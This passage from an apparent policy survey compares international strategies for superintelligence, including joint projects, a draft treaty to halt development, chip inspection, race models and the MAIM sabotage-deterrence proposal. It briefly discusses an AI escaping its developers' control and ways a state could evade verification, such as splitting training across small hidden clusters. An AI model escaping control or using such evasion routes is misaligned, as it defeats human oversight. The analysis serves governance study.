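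Under this design, a country that breaks the rules can be denied chips without its consent. Chips improve so quickly that a country can't rely on a stockpile for long, and companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the key steps in making them. But this penalty works best against countries that depend on imports. It would be hard to use against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. It would also become less effective against China as more Chinese companies trained competitive models on domestic chips, as Meituan has already done.

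The partnership could decide quickly because the US government would make the decisions. Belfield considered voting systems like those of the Security Council, the IAEA and the World Bank, and thought they risked either gridlock or a vote against the United States. Allies could instead object and, if that failed, withdraw. This gives them much less power than MacAskill's plan does, and their power would shrink over time. Allies can credibly threaten to leave while the project needs their money, equipment and researchers, but it may need none of these once it has superintelligence.

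Belfield acknowledges that the partnership might replace about four leading projects with one. He replies that rising costs have already left only a few companies at the frontier, and that Congress and the courts could supervise the partnership. Their oversight would protect Americans better than people in other countries. He would not admit China, because he thinks the risk of espionage is too great. The partners could still reassure Beijing by telling it when large training runs would take place and sharing some test results. The United States would also find it harder to arrange a surprise attack if it had to persuade its allies first.

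Belfield wrote in September 2024, when a US executive order required companies to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so even the first step would now need new support in Washington.

### A partnership without the superpowers

Belfield also considered what American allies could do if Washington refused to share. They could combine Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He doubted they would do this, because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence against China, but he thought the possibility might give them some bargaining power.

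In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose, as their main plan, a joint project without the United States or China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and resources that are too small to stay at the frontier individually. The authors think that if these countries rely on American or Chinese AI, the supplier can copy their data, impose worse terms or cut them off, but that if they avoid it, their economies and armed forces may fall behind. They propose that the countries pool their chips, researchers and data instead.

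Members would contribute money, equipment and people rather than accept limits on their own AI, so they would have less to inspect. The blueprint leaves membership and voting to the founders. It recommends that appointed managers run the project with some freedom while member governments supervise them, to avoid the slow consensus that has hampered some earlier joint ventures. The blueprint sets no penalty for a country that withholds its contribution or passes shared secrets to a company at home.

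The project would start far behind. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to about 1.08 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other G7 countries combined. The European Union plans five large sites with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. If those chips were no faster than H100s, the planned minimum of 500,000 would be less than half the American total for 2025.

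Abecassis and colleagues estimate that a leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028 and a single training run $6.6 billion. A group of rich countries could afford this, though Abecassis and colleagues also cite some forecasts that are several times higher. They hope that better algorithms and a reputation for reliable AI would make up for lower spending. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The 87 include people who moved to California long ago, so the figure counts potential recruits and doesn't predict how many would join.

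The blueprint assumes that the American chips on which the project would mostly run would remain available. The United States could therefore hold the project back with export controls. The project would also add another developer to the race without directly slowing the others. According to the blueprint, it would encourage more responsible practice elsewhere and give members a say in global rules. This bargaining power may be its most useful contribution to a joint strategy, since MacAskill lists a rival allied programme among the threats that might persuade the United States to share control of its own.

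### An agreement to halt

All these projects would continue to build more powerful AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, object that nobody, including an international body, would know how to make superintelligence safe. (This is David Abecassis of MIRI, not Adrien Abecassis, who worked on the blueprint for bridge powers.) Their draft treaty would stop development everywhere until researchers had solved the problem, which might take decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The halt therefore has to cover the whole world, led by those two countries.

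The draft bans members from new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit and about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, and developers may use only methods on an agreed list. Smaller runs need no permission. People can keep using existing models but cannot retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP. The draft also restricts work on better AI chips and research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. Research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis can continue.

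An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. To keep up with fast changes, the head of its technical body could alter the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. A deadlock would therefore leave the existing limits in place, which suits an agreement meant to prevent something.

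Deadlock could also help a government that cheats, because inspecting a suspicious site requires the Council's consensus, and the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues provide other ways to respond. The two countries would each run their own intelligence operation and receive all the technical body's data, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. A member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could also take "protective actions", such as sabotage or military strikes on data centres. It would normally have to try sanctions and diplomacy first. It would not need the Council's permission, but the Council would review the action afterwards.

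The other members promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, but a nuclear-armed government whose data centres were under attack might retaliate anyway. The authors expect that countries would sign such a treaty only if their leaders already understood superintelligence as a threat to everyone, including themselves. This leaves open what would happen if a later leader disagreed.

The arrangement would give the United States and China great power over the other members. The two governments could amend the treaty without the others' consent and decide which AI research was legal throughout the coalition. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but in that time it would have to surrender or disable its larger clusters, and it could still face protective actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council because it reflects who leads in AI and keeps the agreement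 flexible, and they would allow it to expand. They do not explain what would protect other countries if the two governments used the Council for their own ends. China's equal veto is also a large concession to an authoritarian state, but no halt could work without China.

Neither government wanted such a treaty in 2025. One proposal is to start with joint declarations, a hotline between officials and exchanges of information about data centres, then add limits as trust grows.

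### What inspectors can count

Members who distrust one another need to know where the AI chips are and what they are being used for. New chips are the easiest to follow, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest features. Inspectors at a few factories could record each new chip and follow it to its data centre. Belfield suggests giving every advanced chip a unique number, and thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start a register. Inspectors could also check a chip's location by sending it a coded message from a nearby server and timing the reply. If a chip that was supposed to be in Europe was really in China, its reply would arrive slightly too late.

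Chips already in use are harder to track. The MIRI draft gives members 120 days to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) and to place it in a site that inspectors can visit. Officials would compare the declarations with sales records, interview technicians and look for buildings with unusual heat output or electricity use. A site with 100,000 H100s draws roughly 100 megawatts. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and one million H100s to China. Because that estimate is so uncertain, inspectors would struggle to know when they had found all the smuggled chips.

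A small cluster is easier to hide than a large one but takes longer to train a given model. Scher and colleagues estimated both effects, assuming that developers use the chips fairly efficiently:

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach the 10²⁴ limit | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
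| 100 | 4 months | Possibly quite difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult, but the draft allows it without monitoring |

Inspectors must also find out what the declared chips are being used for. Operators may run existing models but not train much larger ones, and the same chips can do both. Training currently requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a model does, so inspectors could allow only slow connections between them. They could also measure power use, install cameras and rerun some of the operator's declared work. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Features built into the chips could eventually replace many inspection visits, but versions able to resist tampering by a state are expected to take two to five years to develop.

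### What is hard to see

Research leaves far fewer traces than a data centre. A few people with ordinary computers might find a new way to build AI, and no satellite would detect it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview many of them and track where they work. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a researcher could move to a country outside the agreement or work secretly in a military laboratory.

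The draft forbids members to fund, host or teach banned research, so a country could not escape responsibility by hiring someone abroad. Inspectors could also check the training runs they monitor for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest secret research. But the draft relies mainly on spies and whistleblowers to detect a small team that a government is determined to hide, and an offer of asylum is of little use to a scientist who cannot leave the country.

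A cheat could also split one large training run among many small sites. Sixty-three sites with 16 H100s each would have about 1,000 in total, and could reach the 10²⁴ limit in 12 days if the chips worked as well as they would in a single building. They would probably be slower. In one experiment Belfield cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites. At that rate, the large run would still take less than a month. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research on this kind of training, but Abecassis and colleagues want bridge powers to develop it so that they can link data centres in different countries. Such research by a partnership of middle powers could therefore make a later halt harder to verify.

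Some dangerous work might require no new training. If existing models can do AI research, a country could make progress while appearing only to use them. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, it was not obvious to them that existing models could speed up progress towards superintelligence in this way, so they concentrated on training. They warned that inspectors would also have to control the use of models once AI could automate much of its own development. Models have improved greatly since then and do a growing share of the leading companies' research, so an agreement signed in December 2026 would probably need such controls from the start. Scher and colleagues do not know how difficult these controls would be.

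### Breakout

Breakout is when a party secretly or suddenly leaves an agreement to get ahead. A country with 100,000 H100s could openly expel the inspectors and pass the 10²⁴ limit in three hours. That alone would not produce a dangerous model, since companies have already trained dozens of larger ones. But the country could reach MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ in about four months, which is how long other members would have to stop it.

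Breakout would take much longer if nobody had any AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then take a decade or more to build what it needed. They would still let chips remain so that people could keep the benefits of existing AI, and they are optimistic that strong monitoring and a will to enforce the rules would be enough. They also mention ways to make breakout harder. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, use chips that stop working unless several governments renew a licence, or keep important data centres in third countries.

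Breakout also becomes easier as algorithms improve. The computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If this continued, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and about two after two years to give the same protection. After three years it would be less than one chip, and inspectors would have to monitor individual computers. Some advances also come suddenly, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

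The draft restricts research for this reason. Inspectors can check the limits on chips fairly well, but those limits stay useful only if the limits on research, which are much harder to check, also hold. Research restrictions that only partly worked would still delay progress. If they slowed algorithmic progress to a quarter of its usual speed, three years' worth would take 12 years.

Belfield accepts that his institutions would make much less sense if better algorithms or training across many sites ended the need for huge data centres. The Forethought plan lets the project change its limit as algorithms improve, and the project's lead, while it lasted, would give it some further protection. A cheat would have to overtake a large project that was still advancing, whereas under a halt it would only have to surpass models that had stopped improving. But the members would keep moving towards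 the superintelligence that Scher and colleagues want to prevent.

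## How rivals react to an attempt to win alone

An actor that tries to win alone must expect its rivals to respond. They can neglect safety to catch up, steal the leader's work or try to sabotage its project. A leader that ignores these responses will overestimate the value of its lead.

### How much safety a leader can afford

A rival willing to cut corners limits how careful the leader can be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes this limit with a simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a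 30 percent chance of disaster.

In the model, a team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI and 1 − e if a rival does, where e stands for enmity. Everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams with an enmity above 1.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by D and chooses a safety level of s. The follower can respond in two ways:

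- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower then gets 1 − e, so this option is worth s(1 − e) to the follower.
- It can overtake the leader by choosing a safety level just below s − D. It then succeeds with about that probability, so this option is worth almost s − D.

Overtaking is better for the follower if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1, without being overtaken. It has no reason to choose a lower level, because it already wins at this one and extra safety improves its chance of success. Armstrong and colleagues give the same limit without writing out the algebra.

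With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.4 without giving the follower a reason to overtake, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. At 0.4, the follower gets 0.2 whether it gives way (0.4 × 0.5) or overtakes (0.4 − 0.2). If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower would get 0.3 by giving way and almost 0.4 by overtaking, so it would overtake with a safety level just under 0.4. The leader would lose the race, and the chance of disaster would still be about 60 percent.

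The chance of disaster changes with the lead and the enmity as follows:

| | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity of 0.25** | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| **Enmity of 0.5** | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| **Enmity of 1** | 90% | 80% | 60% |

Doubling the lead has the same effect on safety as halving the enmity. Export controls and secrecy are meant to lengthen the lead, while shared profits and guarantees of sovereignty are meant to reduce the enmity. The two approaches can conflict. If a policy lengthened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but doubled the enmity from 0.5 to 1, the highest safety level the leader could maintain would fall from 0.4 to 0.3. The enmity that matters here is the follower's, so the leader's good intentions help only if the follower believes in them.

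A lead of 1 in this model is the head start a team would gain by dropping every precaution. Nobody knows how long that is. If it were a year, the gap of about ten weeks between leading American companies would be a lead of roughly 0.2, as in the worked example. A lead of four to eight months over China would be 0.33 to 0.67, which would allow safety levels from 0.67 to 1 with the same enmity. A company's domestic competitors may therefore limit its safety work more than China does.

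### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. A higher maximum means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. With a maximum of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
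| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, they tend to narrow the gap between the best two teams, so the leader has less room to take precautions without falling behind. Extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. If the maximum capability is 4, for example, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five.

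Complete ignorance is safest, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting a corner would win the race. But more knowledge doesn't always mean more danger, despite what the paper's abstract says. The table shows that a race can be more dangerous when each team knows only its own capability than when information is open. According to the paper, this can happen when enmity is low and cutting corners is an effective way to get ahead.

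In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers were close to complete ignorance, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers can compare their published models on the same tests, so they are closer to open information, although they can't see one another's unreleased models. Inspections under an agreement would reveal still more, which could be dangerous if the agreement collapsed and its members started to race. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes trust, and therefore agreement, harder.

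In this model a follower can respond only by changing its safety level. It can't steal the leader's AI, attack the leader or agree to stop.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman consider these other responses in arguing against a national race to superintelligence. For the sake of argument, they accept the view of the race's supporters that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They then argue that a race would be extremely dangerous for the country that started it.

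If the United States expects superintelligence to defeat nuclear deterrents, China and Russia can expect the same. They would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it before it was finished. A limited attack, with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, might seem less risky to them than permanent American dominance. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what was at stake, but then they wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. The United States might keep the project secret, but that would be hard with a project so large. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win themselves, but such a close race would leave no time for safety work.

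If China can steal the project's research or model weights, it can keep up and the United States gains little. Security good enough to prevent the theft gives China a stronger reason to use force.

The United States might also lose control of its own AI. Existing ways of controlling the system might stop working as it grew more capable, and the rapid progress needed for a decisive advantage would leave researchers little time to develop new ones. If the system escaped, it would be as dangerous to the United States as to China.

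Even if the project succeeded, the few people who controlled it would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as foreigners. Katzke and Futerman doubt that constitutional checks would survive this concentration of power, particularly if the government had developed the system quickly and in secret, and they conclude that the race could end democracy even if it was meant to protect it.

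The argument is strongest against people who expect a sudden and decisive victory. It is weaker against Anthropic's version of a democratic lead, which assumes a long contest with no final victory. If AI gives only a moderate military advantage, China has less reason to attack, but the United States also loses less by coming second.

### When restraint pays

Supporters of racing often treat the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race, even though both would prefer that neither did. Katzke and Futerman instead describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same.

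Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a set of payoffs. Each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10p, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better if p is more than one ninth, or about 11 percent. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, p would have to be more than 50 percent. This is why they think that verification that is far from perfect could still make an agreement work. However, nobody has measured these payoffs, and the result depends on how much better mutual restraint is.

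In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the prisoner's dilemma and show how it changes as they add their objections. They warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, but the exact numbers show how much each step contributes. The last column below shows how confident one side would have to be that the other will hold back.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence needed to hold back |
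|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Racing is always better |
| Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Racing is always better |
| Doubt that the winner will dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% (a tie) |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | More than 33% |

The dangers that races add include war, misuse of AI, loss of control and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Research on making AI obey its developers wouldn't solve all of these. Some need laws, international agreements or changes in how institutions work, which take time. A race leaves less time both for these and for technical safety work. If racing doubled the speed of progress, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaced it.

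They then question whether the winner could dominate. An AI at level 30 might easily overpower a country whose AI is at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. A large lead would be difficult to keep because rivals could steal models or sabotage data centres. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, AI companies reached about level two or three, and only level five would protect them from the most determined states.

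These objections alone don't make restraint the better choice. Even at the third step, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Restraint becomes attractive only at the last step, when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of both sides holding back from 3 to 5 because they expect cooperation and deterrence to reduce the remaining dangers. Their case against racing therefore depends on whether joint strategies work.

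### The racers' best reply

The strongest argument for trying to win alone is that an actor that holds back may lose the lead to someone worse, such as a careful company to a reckless one or a democracy to a dictatorship. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States believes that, if it goes ahead, it has a 90 percent chance of controlling superintelligence and a 10 percent chance of a failure that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or gain military dominance. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, it will go ahead, because a 10 percent risk is better than a 20 percent one.

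This result depends on the assumption that Chinese dominance is as bad as human extinction. Suppose a Chinese project also had a 10 percent chance of losing control. Holding back would then carry a 2 percent chance of losing control and an 18 percent chance of Chinese dominance. If the United States thought dominance was less than about 44 percent as bad as losing control, it should hold back. The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme version of this view when discussing whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. He thought accepting Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of humanity.

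*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players race however large the resulting disaster would be. This could happen if a disaster would hit everyone regardless of who caused it, because a country that expects its rival to go ahead anyway can't avoid the danger by waiting and would only give up its chance of winning. In a trust dilemma, by contrast, a worse disaster makes restraint more attractive, because both sides can avoid it by holding back. The disagreement is therefore about whether one side's restraint makes the other more likely to hold back.

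Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country that stops racing gives its rival less to fear and can still use threats or negotiations to influence what the rival does. They don't say whether a country should race against an opponent certain to race whatever happens, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. In 2025, they saw few signs that a true race had begun. Governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, and researchers still moved between countries. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, similarly concluded in October that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

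That evidence weakens the claim that China will race whatever the United States does. It doesn't show that the United States could safely stop alone, because Chinese companies are close enough behind to take the lead without a special national effort. The argument for racing is much weaker against an offer to slow down together, because the United States could resume while still ahead if China refused or inspectors found it cheating.

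Some researchers also think that a faster race could reduce the risk of war. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, includes opposing views on this. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a fast and open race would shorten it. Miles Brundage thinks that competition is already making developers cut corners on safety and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, openness does not stop close competitors from taking risks, which supports Brundage's concern. But the model doesn't include war, so it can't show whether Kreps is right that openness would prevent one.

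### Whether a rival would attack

Role-play exercises offer some evidence about what the losing side might do. In the game Intelligence Rising, participants play the leaders of governments and AI companies as AI becomes more powerful. Gruetzemacher and colleagues described in 2024 what the organisers saw in 43 games over four years. Katzke and Futerman cite these games because countries that came second regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Such a country would probably feel justified in attacking if no treaty guaranteed its autonomy after the winner deployed its AI. In some games, players reached international agreements, but these did not always hold.

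These games show that sensible people can end up at war when they believe one side is about to win everything. The games are weaker evidence of how often this would happen in reality, because players don't have to live with the results of a war. The games also assume from the start that AI will transform the world, while real leaders would have to be convinced of this.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why a real government might not attack. Its leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, or doubt that they could destroy the rival's programme. They would also hesitate to attack a nuclear power over work that looked harmless. But in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept a shift in the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see that a rival's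 AI was rapidly improving itself. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories more likely to end in war.

The danger would be smaller if nuclear deterrents could survive superintelligence. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that they could. A country planning to destroy every enemy missile at once couldn't test its plan under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its control systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its bombs. If Fearon is right, a country that lost the race could still protect itself and would have little reason to start a war. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that governments act on what they believe, so a government might attack because it wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail.

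### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 to use this threat of attack as a deterrent. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each major power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed about to give its owner overwhelming power. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explained the proposal further and replied to its critics. It works in four steps:

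1. Detection: Each country uses spies and other sources to watch its rivals' chips, data centres and researchers. The main thing it looks for is "intelligence recursion", which means AI research that runs without any human involvement. This is the most complete form of recursive self-improvement.
2. Threat: The country tells its rivals what kinds of development it will not tolerate and how its response will grow more severe if they continue.
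3. Sabotage: If a rival ignores the warning, the country might first interfere secretly with its training runs. It could then use open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.
4. Restraint: Because they expect sabotage, governments give up the attempt to win alone or choose slower and less dangerous methods. They can use the extra time to negotiate limits and inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage is possible because the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and are too big and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies also have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. The original proposal recommends building data centres far from cities to limit deaths from a possible strike.

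Under MAIM, a state would sabotage a rival's AI before it is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM could work even if nobody knew who carried out the sabotage, since the risk of sabotage is itself a deterrent.

A government can make such threats without its rivals' consent, so MAIM can begin as a unilateral strategy. But its purpose is to stop anyone from winning alone, including the government that makes the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will lead to a multilateral strategy, because governments that can already stop one another's projects have a reason to agree on rules for doing so.

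### Unclear red lines

A threat works best if the other side knows what will trigger it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that MAIM's red lines are unclear and that countries could not monitor them. It also warns that AI research might go from full automation to superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts this takes months or years, and that countries could choose an earlier red line if necessary.

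They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid.

But a blackout is obvious to everyone, whereas companies automate their research gradually and in private. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the heavy use of AI coding agents may already be an early stage of self-improvement. A company could automate much more and still have a few employees approve the work, so its research would never be fully autonomous. Rivals would have to decide how little human involvement was too little and find out how much remained.

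Even a clear red line might not deter a determined government. Mueller and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND observe that a country loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or suffers an attack, so it might decide that it has nothing to lose by continuing. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the country would still have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. The threat of attack would probably work better if it applied only to the most dangerous methods, because a government could then comply and keep most of the benefits of its AI industry.

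### Hidden projects

To carry out its threats, a country must know what its rivals are doing. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, lists limited visibility among the reasons that AI is harder to deter than nuclear attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two mistakes this could cause. American intelligence might see China buying large numbers of chips for a national cloud service and think it was racing to build superintelligence. Or it might watch the chips closely and miss a new algorithm that made them far more effective. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though the United States had been following Chinese AI for years.

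False alarms could outnumber real ones. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of making a real attempt to win alone in any year. Suppose also that intelligence agencies detect 80 percent of real attempts but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. They would raise an alarm in 13.5 percent of years, and about 70 percent of those alarms would be false, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that was not trying to win alone.

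Spying can also make matters worse. A spy who can check a rival's progress can probably steal its research too, so the rival has good reason to keep spies out. The rival may also spread false information to make its AI look less advanced. And if each side thinks the other is about to attack, each has a reason to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would be dangerous in a race to superintelligence with or without MAIM. They want governments to share more information about their data centres and to introduce inspections. These measures would help, but MAIM still makes mistakes more dangerous, because it encourages governments to act on what their spies tell them. Introducing inspections before threats would be safer, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to accept inspections only when threats give them a reason to.

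### Escalation

MAIM might also fail because governments couldn't carry out their threats. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to block it. If both sides nevertheless believed the threats, they would watch each other's AI projects anxiously, and any misunderstanding could start a war.

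Hendrycks and Khoja say that the race itself creates this danger. They think governments would consider sabotage anyway, and that agreeing on a series of gradual responses would make a sudden attack less likely. This is a fair point if the alternative is an uncontrolled race, but less convincing if it is a slower race in which neither side expects the other to attack.

The milder responses may also become harder to use. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI developers could use their own systems to find and repair security flaws. If the developers' networks became very secure, rivals might be able to threaten them only with missiles. Better algorithms could also reduce the need for large data centres, which are the easiest targets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect that MAIM would at most delay dangerous AI, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope only that it will last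 for some years. The delay could help safety research, but governments might use it to train AI to defeat their enemies, which could make the AI more inclined to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether MAIM is worth trying.

Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would keep up with the other in AI, improve its intelligence gathering and make its society more resistant to AI-enabled attacks. Each would also spread out and protect its data centres to make a successful attack unlikely. Hendrycks and Khoja oppose such heavy protection because they think it may make a country appear to be preparing to dominate the others. Mazarr's plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, so that no country gains a sudden advantage. If one country did pull far ahead within a few months, its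 well-protected data centres would make it very hard to stop.

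## How the speed of AI progress changes the choice

Most joint strategies, like Mazarr's plan, depend to some degree on gradual progress. Diplomats, inspectors and legislators probably won't work much faster just because AI researchers do. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, gives countries 120 days to declare their chips. If AI had made research ten times as fast, developers could make more than three years of progress at today's pace before that deadline. Sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction also takes time to prepare. An actor that needs nobody's agreement loses less when time is short, and a fast takeoff also makes its lead more valuable.

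### How a lead grows

Suppose the front-runner builds an AI that multiplies its research speed by k, and its nearest rival is L months from building the same thing. In those L months, the front-runner makes as much progress as it would have made in k × L months at its old pace. If its lead is three months and k is 2, it will be six months ahead, measured at the old pace, when the rival gets the same speed-up. If k is 10, it will be 30 months ahead.

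METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described the effect of a threefold speed-up in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). Every year would bring as much improvement as the three years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5. A gap of 30 months is slightly shorter than those three years.

The size of k also determines how far the rival has got when the front-runner reaches superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence is five years of ordinary progress beyond the AI that causes the speed-up. If k is 2, the front-runner needs 30 months, and a rival three months behind has covered 90 percent of the distance by then. If k is 10, the front-runner needs six months, and the rival is halfway. If k is 20, the front-runner needs three months and finishes just as the rival starts. Nobody knows the real distance, and k would probably rise as the AI improved.

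### What shrinks the lead

The calculation assumes that the rival works at its old pace until it has built the same AI. But the rival might get help earlier, and the front-runner might gain less speed than it hoped. The table shows how several such changes would affect a three-month lead. Each figure is the front-runner's lead, in months of ordinary progress, when the rival gets the full speed-up.

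| | k = 2 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **The rival keeps its old pace** | 6 | 30 |
| **Half of all progress comes from suppliers that serve both** | 4.5 | 16.5 |
| **The rival steals the AI after one month** | 4 | 12 |
| **Only researchers' work speeds up, and computing power stays scarce** | 4 | 7.6 |
| **The rival gets half the extra speed by copying** | 4 | 5.5 |
| **The rival gets all the extra speed at once** | 3 | 3 |

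Copying matters so much because the lead depends on the ratio of the front-runner's speed to the rival's. If the rival works at r times its old pace while it catches up, the lead becomes k × L / r. A rival that distils the front-runner's model, or pays to use it for its own research, might get half the extra speed. With a k of 10, it would work at 5.5 times its old pace and reach the speed-up in about 17 days instead of three months.

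Theft has a similar effect. In the table, the rival steals the AI that caused the speed-up but not the better models that the front-runner has built since. It is still 12 months of ordinary progress behind, but at its new speed it can close that gap in about five weeks. The rival would also need enough chips to run the stolen AI.

The front-runner and its rivals also buy from many of the same suppliers. When TSMC makes a better chip, every developer that can buy it benefits. The front-runner's AI researchers contribute little to these hardware improvements, so if half of ordinary progress came from hardware that both sides could buy, a tenfold speed-up in research would make the front-runner's overall progress only 5.5 times as fast. Export controls are meant to stop a foreign rival from benefiting from better hardware, but they don't restrict domestic competitors.

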